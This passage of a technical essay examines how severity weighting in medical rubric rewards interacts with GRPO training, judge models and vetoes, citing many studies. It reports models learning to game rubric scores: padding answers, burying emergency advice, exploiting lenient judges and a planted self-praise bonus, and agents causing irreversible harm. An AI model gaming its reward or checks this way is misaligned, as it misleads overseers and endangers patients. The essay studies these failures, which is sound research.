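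Abhishek and colleagues' main table doesn't support so strong a claim. The average and the CVaR of the worst 5% rank the 11 models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average risk of 0.463 and a CVaR of 3.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower average of 0.449 but a higher CVaR of 3.78. From the safest model to the riskiest, the average rises about 14-fold and the CVaR only fivefold, so the average separates the models more in relative terms. Abhishek and colleagues also note that a model may get a low risk score by refusing to answer, which could be a severe omission in medicine.

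*ERRORQUAKE* reports the clearest case of two models with the same error rate but different proportions of severe errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. On the fitted curves, the number of errors at or above a given severity falls about 4.5-fold per point of severity for DeepSeek and 13-fold for Ministral. Severe fabrications therefore made up a larger share of DeepSeek's higher-severity errors, a difference that the error rate does not reflect.

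Wang reports that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had clearly different slopes despite similar error rates. That figure comes from human scoring, but the human raters graded only 519 answers from 15 of the models, and 15 models make only 105 pairs. Scores from language-model judges, which cover all 21 models, gave 31 pairs. The ranking of models by slope also depended heavily on the number of severity levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. The slope had a similarly weak correlation (0.13) with a simpler measure, the ratio of errors of severity 3 or more to errors of severity 1 or more. *ERRORQUAKE* makes it plausible that models with equal error rates differ in how bad their errors are, but it doesn't establish which models make the worse errors.

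Other measures of severity can miss the danger to the patient entirely. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) scores medical answers by searching for risky wording, such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses, warnings, and advice to seek urgent care. It adds up hand-set weights for these phrases and divides the sum by a factor that grows slowly with the length of the answer. Doshi tested the score on three small, dated models with 200 synthetic patient questions, and the models differed most in their highest scores.

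Doshi acknowledges that the score measures wording, not truth. For the heartburn message, the urgent advice "Call an ambulance now" raises the good answer's risk score, so the answer that omits it scores as safer. In Doshi's test, the largest of the three models used urgent wording in 33.5% of its answers, compared with 2.0% and 0.5% for the smaller ones. Some of that urgency was surely correct, since one question came from someone who had had chest tightness and shortness of breath for hours and asked whether to wait at home.

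Developers often quote a different kind of average, a model's score on tests of medical or general knowledge. An earlier version of the NOHARM study found correlations of only 0.61 to 0.64 between its safety results and such benchmarks, so the benchmarks accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety results between models. The later version compares NOHARM with six public benchmarks. The typical benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation in NOHARM's main score and 53% in severe-harm rates. Among the better half of the models, as ranked by each benchmark, these figures fell to 20% and 9%.

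Some of that fall is a statistical effect. Correlations usually shrink when the comparison covers only similar models, and severe-harm rates based on so few effective cases are noisy enough to weaken any correlation. So the low correlations don't prove that knowledge and safety are less closely related among the best models. But a hospital choosing between two leading models would learn very little from their knowledge scores about which one makes fewer severe errors.

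## How good points in an answer can pay for a dangerous fault

A weighted sum can hide a dangerous fault in a single answer, even before scores are averaged across answers. Suppose a longer heartburn rubric gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of eight minor criteria, such as naming a further warning sign or giving diet advice, for a maximum of 34. An answer that consists only of "Call an ambulance now" scores 10/34, or 0.29. An answer that covers everything except the ambulance scores 24/34, or 0.71.

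This is compensation, in which an answer makes up for failing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. The weights do rank the criteria correctly, since the advice to call an ambulance is worth more than three times as much as any other item. But an answer with only that advice outscores an answer with everything else only if the advice is worth more than all the other criteria together, which here means more than 24 points. To hold the answer without it down to 0.10, the advice would have to be worth 216 points, and HealthBench's scale stops at 10. The weight needed also rises whenever someone adds another minor criterion, even though the heart attack is no more dangerous.

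Compensation does little damage if the weights reflect real differences in harm. In the invented harm figures, leaving out the ambulance advice was 264 times as bad as leaving out the diet advice. At that ratio, the ambulance advice would be worth 792 points, and the answer without it would score 0.03. Compensation becomes a problem when weights on a compressed scale are added up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the alternative from decision theory, a non-compensatory rule, under which a poor result on one critical criterion limits the total.

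Some rubrics label a criterion essential but still let an answer make up for missing it with other points. Gunjal and colleagues told the language model that wrote their rubrics to label a criterion essential if omitting it "invalidates the response". But they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7, so an answer that missed the only essential criterion and met three important ones would still get 2.1 of 3.1 points, or 0.68.

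Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure the problem as failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. In the heartburn case it is 0.71, if the ambulance is the only core criterion. It averaged 0.950 across 60 rubrics written by experts, half of them for command-line computing tasks and half for other professional work. The measure uses the core criterion with the least weight in each rubric, so it is almost automatically high for long rubrics. More worryingly, 10 of the 48 rubrics they could rank tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. However, a language model playing five personas judged what was essential, so the rubric writers may sometimes have been right.

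Safety penalties can be far smaller than the credit for skill. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, adds up scores for nine therapeutic skills, each from 0 to 1, and subtracts 0.1 for each of four kinds of unsafe behaviour. Raising one skill by one point on its original 0-to-6 scale adds 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for a safety violation.

### Rubrics that drop severity

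In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) leave severity out of the reward. They condensed physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health-data tasks into 29 reusable ones, and a language model picks those relevant to each prompt. Each good criterion met counts +1, each bad one counts -1, and the reward is the average over the criteria picked. If the model picked the heartburn rubric's nine good criteria and one bad criterion, for recommending diclofenac, the good answer would get 0.9, and the no-ambulance, diclofenac and no-diet answers would each get 0.8.

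Models trained this way scored close to models trained on the physicians' own case-specific rubrics when evaluated with HealthBench's original weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that counting criteria equally "does not capture differences in criterion severity or importance", and say they did it to simplify computation and make training steadier. The good results don't show that ignoring severity is safe, because the evaluation was itself a weighted sum, in which one missed emergency lowers the score only slightly. The training prompts also concerned tasks such as interpreting health data and writing clinical notes, where emergencies are presumably rare.

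### When a second dangerous fault is free

Clipping negative totals to zero also removes the difference between a harmful answer and a more harmful one. Suppose the rubric deducts 10 points for recommending diclofenac and another 10 for telling the person to climb the stairs again to see whether the pain returns. An answer earns 6 points for naming a warning sign and giving diet advice, but loses 10 for recommending diclofenac. Its total is -4, which clips to 0. If it also tells the person to climb the stairs again, the total falls to -14, which clips to 0 as well. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so it would not favor the first version over the second.

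Larger penalties make this worse. If each dangerous recommendation subtracted 40 points, a single one would outweigh all 34 positive points. Clipping would then give any answer containing one the minimum score, however good the rest was, and a second dangerous recommendation would not lower the score further.

*RAR^2* (2026) solves this part of the problem by using the same fraction as the reward without clipping it. The two poor answers then get -0.12 and -0.41, so training can favor the one with the higher reward.

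### Scoring higher, answering worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests most directly whether models learn to exploit compensation. The researchers scored each medical model in two ways. Rubric coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, the kind developers usually publish, and is based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians also wrote and which the training never used. These criteria check whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

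The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection whose medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each. Training used GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Another language model judged each answer against the criteria, and the reward was the clipped weighted sum. The researchers call this baseline Rubric-RL and ran it three times with different random seeds.

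The 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. In a repeat of the 4B runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. The usual HealthBench score improved steadily, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the drop.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be too wordy or indirect. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Two judges who compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of decided pairs and the other in 94%.

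These results are consistent with good points making up for a dangerous fault, but they don't show that the model stopped giving vital advice. Appropriateness also falls when an answer gives the advice but buries it, as in the 911 example. The researchers didn't count how many emergencies each model missed, so the 28-point drop doesn't mean that severe errors rose by 28 points.

### What the reward pays for

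A model can gain more reward by compensating for a serious fault than by fixing it, because some criteria are easier to meet than others and a weighted sum doesn't account for difficulty. The expected reward is the sum, over all criteria, of each criterion's share of the points times the probability of meeting it. Suppose a model calls for an ambulance in 60% of the cases that need one. Raising that to 70% adds 0.03 to the expected reward in the heartburn rubric, while raising four minor criteria from 50% to 90% adds 0.14 and needs no clinical judgement.

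The researchers checked this incentive before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one small edit to each, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points. Naming a concrete item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised it by 7.3. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, because no criterion forbade it. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one more rubric item gains about 6 points.

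Deleting the advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, which is hard to distinguish from no loss because merely paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by 1.1 points. The loss is also smaller than expected from the weights alone. In the one medical rubric that the researchers print in part, the maximum is 233 points, so a 10-point criterion is worth 4.3 points out of 100. Perhaps other sentences repeated the deleted advice, or the judge credited the answer anyway.

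### Groups that must hold together

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, keeps the content of the criteria and changes how they combine. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, working out the cause and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
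3. It ends the description with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. An example is delaying urgent care.
4. Each group gets the summed weight of its criteria, counting penalties as positive numbers.
5. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that hold.

Without the failure clauses, the formula is

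$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k},\qquad \tilde w_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group *k*, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 otherwise. For a penalty, complying means avoiding the error. If the answer fails any criterion in the group, the product is zero and the whole group receives no credit.

Here is one way to group the heartburn criteria, leaving out the penalty for the stairs:

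| Group | Criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent action | Ambulance (10), heart as possible cause (3), rest and don't drive (3) | 16 |
| Further checks | Three minor criteria (9) | 9 |
| Treatment | Diet advice and two other minor criteria (9), no diclofenac (10) | 19 |

With conjunctive groups, the answer that lacks only the ambulance advice scores 28/44, or 0.64, a little less than before. The answer that gives only the ambulance advice scores 0 because it completes no group. The two answers are still in the wrong order, and the gap between them is wider.

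The researchers' published example has the same weakness. A patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the groups are emergency recognition (59 points), possible diagnoses (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that never recommends urgent evaluation fails emergency recognition but can still earn 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. If it also failed clear communication because it lacked a closing safety message, it would earn 0.66. Possible diagnoses count twice as much as emergency recognition because their criteria carried more points in total, not because errors there were judged more severe.

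What grouping does change is the value of an isolated point. If the criteria hold independently, raising the probability $p_i$ of meeting one criterion raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{\sum_\ell \tilde w_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

Meeting a criterion is worth little unless the model is also likely to meet the others in its group. This discourages padding, but it can also weaken the incentive to give vital advice. If the model meets each of the other two criteria for urgent action half the time, the ambulance advice is worth 16/44 × 0.25, or 0.09, compared with 0.29 under the weighted sum. If it meets each of them 95% of the time, the advice is worth 0.33.

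The edit tests show the same pattern. The table gives the change in reward for each edit, and its last column is for a judge who gives one overall score.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | -0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -5.8 | -4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | -0.9 | -0.8 | -2.2 | -1.2 |
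| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

ProRubric gives less reward for naming an item and penalizes a needless test heavily. Deleting the key advice still lowers the score very little, probably because the untrained model's answer had often failed that group already and had no points left to lose there. ProRubric therefore seems to work mainly by reducing the reward for padding.

The 4B model scored 36.8 for appropriateness after training with ProRubric, compared with 26.0 with Rubric-RL, and its coverage was 35.0 rather than 32.1. The 8B model reached 45.8 for appropriateness. Both appropriateness scores are well below those of the untrained models, which were 54.1 and 62.5. The researchers point out that ProRubric still adds the groups together, so extra material continues to raise the reward. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

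### Weights, length and other explanations

The researchers also changed one thing at a time in the 4B model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum (Rubric-RL) | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
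| Weighted sum, one heavy criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The second row of the controls matters most for severity weighting. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion but tripled the weight of those tagged critical (13.5% of the total). They set the weights of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to zero, and the weight of criteria that required needless tests (2.6%) to -1. Appropriateness was 25.3 instead of 26.0, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The answers became slightly longer.

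Moderate reweighting had no measurable effect, but the change in weights was small. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling the critical ones would have raised their share of the positive points from 13.5% to about 38%. An answer could fail every critical criterion and keep 62% of the points. In a rubric of 30 criteria, it could fail one of the four critical ones and keep about 90%. In the shorter heartburn rubric, tripling the weight of the ambulance criterion to 30 would be enough to rank the two answers correctly. The experiment doesn't show what a ratio of 24:1 or 264:1 would do.

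The result with the added criterion suggests that a heavy weight can improve a weighted sum when it is placed on the right criterion. This one required that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it carried 17% to 33% of the enlarged total weight. Appropriateness rose by 8.2 points, which was most of ProRubric's gain. The researchers rightly discount this result because the added criterion nearly duplicates what the consensus criteria check, but it still counts somewhat against their conclusion that aggregation is the main cause.

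Length alone doesn't explain the collapse, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The drift penalty restored appropriateness, but mostly by keeping the model close to where it started. The choice of judge affects the size of the effect more than its direction. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the untrained model 33.7, Rubric-RL 14.4, ProRubric 20.3, and plain groups with the original wording 22.4. By these scores, rewriting the criteria and adding failure clauses didn't help.

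Ordinary fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning with any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. Its appropriateness reached 66.3, and its coverage was about equal to ProRubric's. Picking the best of six answers probably gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a flawed score than 300 steps of reinforcement learning. However, the fine-tuned models lost accuracy on other tests, including a medical examination.

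### Vetoes in medical training

A veto prevents compensation outright for the faults it covers. *CARE* (2026), which uses vetoes to stop models from gaming rubrics in general, multiplies the ordinary reward *R* by a product:

$$R_{\text{veto}}=R\prod_{i\in V}q_i$$

$V$ is the set of criteria that carry a veto. If $V$ includes the ambulance advice, the answer without that advice scores 0 and the answer with only that advice still scores 0.29, so the two are now in the right order.

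A dangerous answer that gets a reward of 0 still scores the same as a blank page. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Doctor-R1* by using negative rewards. They trained a model to hold consultations, and a judge scored each turn on eight qualities. A turn that falls below the threshold for safety gets -1.0, one that fails on reasoning or accuracy gets -0.75, and any other turn gets a weighted sum of its scores. They added the fixed penalties because a weighted sum can punish catastrophic errors too lightly through what they call an "averaging-out" effect. The model scored 36.3 on HealthBench, compared with 25.1 before training and 32.6 after training without any turn-by-turn reward. That last run left out both the weighted sum and the penalties, so the comparison can't show how much the penalties contributed.

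*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a similar rule for a model that teaches clinical reasoning. Rewards for friendliness had made the tutor too agreeable, so its developers gave a large negative reward to any response that failed to correct life-threatening reasoning, whatever its tone.

Vetoes can also apply so often that the model learns nothing. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a simulated emergency department for training models that use tools, where the reward is zero whenever a model fails any safety-critical criterion. Of its 2,255 criteria, 515 (23%) carry this veto. Models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria on a task and scored 0. On workflows with many steps, they typically met 40% to 60% of the criteria but almost never passed all the vetoes. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group score 0 about 66% of the time, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward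 to learn from. ProRubric with a single group had a similar problem, since 63% to 66% of its groups of answers received identical rewards.

So far Dent has used HealthCraft only to evaluate models and warns that the reward isn't ready for training. In a small pilot, models met 92.9% of the criteria in tasks designed to reward restraint, so training might only reinforce habits they already had. Dent leaves comparing this veto with a softer one to future work.

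Others have built softer versions outside medicine. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so a single borderline result doesn't remove the reward. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, scores several dimensions. Breaking a strict criterion brings a penalty for that criterion's whole dimension, but the other dimensions still count.

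A veto can also be kept separate from the reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes using rubrics only to accept or reject whole groups of answers before the model learns from them. This worked better than adding the rubric score to the reward, including on a medical dataset. But the model receives no penalty for the rejected answers.

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model to conduct psychiatric interviews, aiming to improve diagnosis, communication and safety together. After training, under-triage in 256 deliberately difficult simulated cases fell from 30.5% to 12.9%, and contraindicated advice fell from 6.2% to 0.8%. These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show which part of the reward reduced the errors. In a separate test with psychiatrists playing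 patients, the trained model also took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained one, which gave it far more chances to uncover a danger.

### Two hard cases for each design

A design should still produce sensible scores when someone assigns a criterion the wrong severity or when an answer contains more than one severe fault. The table shows both cases for the heartburn rubric. In the last column, a physician has mistakenly marked the diet advice as critical, and an otherwise perfect answer leaves it out. "Larger weights" means 50 points for anything critical, with clipping.

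| Design | No ambulance | No ambulance, plus diclofenac | No diet advice, wrongly marked critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 10 points for critical items | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Larger weights | 0.32 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Veto | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunctive groups | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| One overall judgement | Judge decides | Judge decides | Judge decides |

Larger weights limit the damage from the grading mistake and still lower the score for the second fault. Without clipping, the second fault lowers the score further, because the answer with both faults falls to -0.35. But someone has to keep raising the weights as rubrics grow.

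The veto handles both cases badly. It penalizes an answer as much for omitting a diet tip as for failing to advise calling an ambulance, and once an answer has omitted the ambulance, recommending diclofenac adds no further penalty. The model could even learn to give diet advice in place of something more useful.

Conjunctive groups can go wrong even without a grading mistake, because missing any one criterion voids its whole group. Even with the diet advice at its proper 3 points, leaving it out voids the treatment group and lowers the score to 0.57, below the 0.64 for leaving out the ambulance. A second severe fault lowers the score further here only because it falls in another group. If the ambulance and diclofenac criteria were in the same group, missing both would give the same score as missing one.

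A judge that gives one overall score could treat the diet advice as trivial and mark an answer down further for a second fault. In the ProRubric experiments, this method did as well as conjunctive groups, and at 8B it scored 47.6 to ProRubric's 45.8. But the experiments didn't test either of these cases, and the judge, rather than the physicians, would decide how severe each fault is.

The most promising design vetoes the ordinary score of any answer with a severe fault and replaces it with -1 for one such fault or -2 for two. Good points then can't offset a severe fault, and a second one still lowers the score. The veto should cover only faults that several clinicians have independently graded severe, the standard used in NOHARM. That would probably be a far smaller share of criteria than the 23% in HealthCraft. Misgraded criteria remain a danger, but developers can find many of them by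 reading the vetoed answers that would otherwise have scored highest. If a physician sees nothing dangerous in such an answer, either the severity grade or the judge's verdict is wrong.

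## Whether severity weights survive training

If an answer with one severe fault gets a reward of -1 and an answer with two gets -2, training should push the model away from the second answer more strongly. But GRPO compares answers only within a group, so it can push the model away from both equally when they are in different groups. A severity weight can also disappear earlier, when a reward model learns from people's choices or when a judge misreads an answer.

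### Pairwise choices leave out the size of the gap

Many reward models learn from experts who see two answers and pick the better one. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, set out by Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The probability that an expert prefers answer *A* to answer *B* depends on the difference between their rewards:

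$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose experts compare a good answer about heartburn with one that leaves out diet advice, and then with one that leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. They prefer the good answer both times, so both comparisons get the same label, which doesn't show that the second omission could kill the patient.

No finite gap in reward gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening both gaps for as long as it runs. At a gap of 5, the predicted probability is 99.3%, and widening the gap further can add at most 0.7 percentage points. Both gaps therefore tend to end up about the same size.

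If the experts sometimes disagree, the data determine the size of the reward gap between two answers, but the gap measures the experts' agreement, not the harm. If 95% of them prefer the good answer to the no-diet answer, the gap is 2.9. If 99% prefer it to the no-ambulance answer, the gap is 4.6, or 1.6 times as large. In the invented harm figures, the ratio was 264. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of such a reward model as a "single, uncalibrated scalar".

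Experts could also grade how much better the preferred answer is. The developer then turns the grade into a margin *m* and trains the reward model on the loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B)-m)}}$$

With a margin of 1 for a mild fault and 24 for a severe one, the reward gap for the severe fault has to be 23 points wider to bring the loss equally low. This restores the size of the difference, but only because someone has put the severity weights back in by hand. The margin also sets only a minimum, since a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further. Training the model to predict a severity score would be simpler if the reward is meant to match that score.

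Adding a safety label doesn't solve the problem either. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains a separate cost model for harm. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the cost model learns from comparisons of which answer is safer and from labels marking each answer safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point, with unsafe answers above it and safe answers below, but they don't specify whether an unsafe answer should score 1 or 100.

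### A heavy weight multiplies a judge's mistake

Rubrics avoid this problem because the points are written down, but a judge has to apply them. In the group of four heartburn answers, the no-ambulance answer had a reward of 0.60 and an advantage of -0.99. If the judge wrongly credits it with advice to call an ambulance, its reward rises to 1.00 and its advantage to +0.73, so training makes the answer more probable. Wrongly crediting the no-diet answer with diet advice only raises its advantage from +0.77 to +1.00.

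Training also pushes the model toward answers that produce such mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it, and gave more weight to errors on heavier criteria.

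| Training judge | Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Wrong share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in only 10.3% of its verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers, so testing the judge before training would have badly understated the problem. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving at the end of training. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

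The judge made three kinds of mistake, each of which could hide a missing instruction to call an ambulance. In 36.0% of the mistakes, it marked a compound criterion as met when the answer met only part of it, such as "rest" for "rest and don't drive". In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, such as counting "this could be serious" as advice to get help. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something merely related, such as "see a doctor" for "call an ambulance". The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, with the three kinds in similar proportions.

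In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 training answers that medical judges had credited for meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Because the judges had already credited these answers, the rates aren't ordinary error rates, but they show that the credit often didn't depend on the deleted advice.

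Heavier weights make this worse because they increase the reward for finding a phrase that fools the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bonus of this kind to HealthBench training. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself, which is slightly more than the 0.40 that the ambulance advice carries in the heartburn rubric. Training Qwen3-4B without any bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1 while the model's training reward kept rising. Bonuses for favored words and for blessing phrases did less damage (44.4 and 43.2), and the model never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular format.

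Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge score separately whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion then gets the lowest of the three scores. With other changes to the training, this raised scores on the hard part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points over the alternatives they tried. Using the strong judge only for the few heavily weighted criteria, where a wrong verdict does the most damage, would be cheaper.

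The method also adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to kinds of criteria that the model often fails. It keeps contraindications weighted above essential points, and essential points above optional ones. This preserves the order of the grades but not the ratios between their weights, so a criterion that began with three times the weight of another could end up with barely more.

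### Normalization removes the size of a penalty

Suppose seven of eight answers to the heartburn message are equally good and the eighth has one fault that costs *w*. The eighth answer is $\frac{7}{8}w$ below the group's mean, and the standard deviation is $\frac{\sqrt7}{8}w$. GRPO divides one by the other:

$$A_{\text{fault}}=-\frac{\frac78 w}{\frac{\sqrt7}{8}w}=-\sqrt7\approx-2.65,\qquad A_{\text{others}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt7}\approx+0.38$$

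The weight *w* cancels when the advantage is calculated, so an answer that omits advice to call an ambulance and one that omits a diet tip each get an advantage of -2.65. A penalty of a million points would give the same result. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of *G* answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, whatever the rewards.

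Severity weights matter when answers in the same group have different faults, such as when one answer omits the advice to call an ambulance, another omits the diet advice, and the other six have no faults.

| Severity ratio | No ambulance | No diet advice | Faultless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | -1.73 | -1.73 | +0.58 |
| 5:1 | -2.59 | -0.15 | +0.46 |
| 24:1 | -2.64 | +0.27 | +0.40 |
| 264:1 | -2.65 | +0.37 | +0.38 |

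Raising the ratio from 1:1 to 5:1 has a large effect. Raising it further discourages the answer that omits the ambulance only slightly more, and mainly causes training to reinforce the answer without diet advice almost as strongly as a faultless one.

A heavier weight also makes the penalty for a fault larger relative to ordinary variation in the other scores. If the other seven rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer with a fault that puts it 0.08 below their average has an advantage of -0.72, and one 0.40 below has an advantage of -2.16. Doubling the larger penalty to 0.80 increases the size of the advantage by only 15%.

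Training loses the most information about severity between prompts. A group of answers in which one omits diet advice produces as strong an update as a group in which one omits the advice to call an ambulance. If mild faults are far more common, most of the training signal will come from them. This may partly explain why tripling the weight of critical criteria had no measurable effect in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. CRS-Triage, the emergency classifier, responded to heavier penalties, but it learns from the penalty for each error rather than from comparisons within a group.

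The most direct test of heavier penalties comes from outside medicine. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained models on 1,295 office tasks that required software tools. Every request was harmless, but in about 12% of runs a hidden hazard meant that acting without checking was likely to do irreversible damage. Checking always reduced the reward slightly. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present. "Harm cap" is GRPO with a limit on the harm rate, and TAP is the researchers' own method.

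| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GRPO with harm cap | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Even with penalties eight times as large, every model was more dangerous than before training. The result won't transfer fully to medical rubrics. In Dong and colleagues' tasks, the careless action usually earned a good reward because the hazard was usually absent, whereas a rubric penalizes every answer that fails to recommend an ambulance when one is needed. A medical reward based on what happened to patients would be much closer to these tasks, since most people with heartburn would survive even if the advice they got was bad.

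### When every answer makes the same omission

If none of the eight answers in a group says to call an ambulance, no severity weight can help, because GRPO compares answers only within their group. A model that gives this advice once in 100 tries will omit it from all eight answers in about 92% of groups. Scores on the rubric's other criteria will still vary, so from these groups the model learns only about things like diet advice. Normalization then scales up those small differences so that they count as much as large ones.

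*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that across 215,608 mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong and teach the model nothing. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such groups, which saves computing time but doesn't produce the missing advice.

A severity penalty seldom affects training when the harmful recommendation is rare, because it has no effect in groups of answers that don't include that recommendation. If a model recommends diclofenac in one answer out of 1,000, only 0.8% of groups of eight answers will contain an example, and 6% of groups of 64.

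### Variants that keep the weight

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO, another variant, does. A response then has an advantage of -0.35 if it is the only one in its group that fails to recommend an ambulance, and -0.07 if it is the only one that omits the diet tip. This restores the 5:1 ratio from the rubric.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, weakens the training signal from rare errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this division inflates the advantages in a group split seven to one, because the group's spread is so small. That is usually considered a flaw, but a careful model's severe errors would mostly appear in such groups. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one failure in eight produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% as large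 under Dr. GRPO. A severity ratio of 5:1 would easily make up for the difference, but a ratio close to 1:1 would not.

Evidence on whether dropping the division helps is mixed:

- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better answers without it when the rewards came from a noisy Bradley-Terry-style reward model, and no difference in mathematics.
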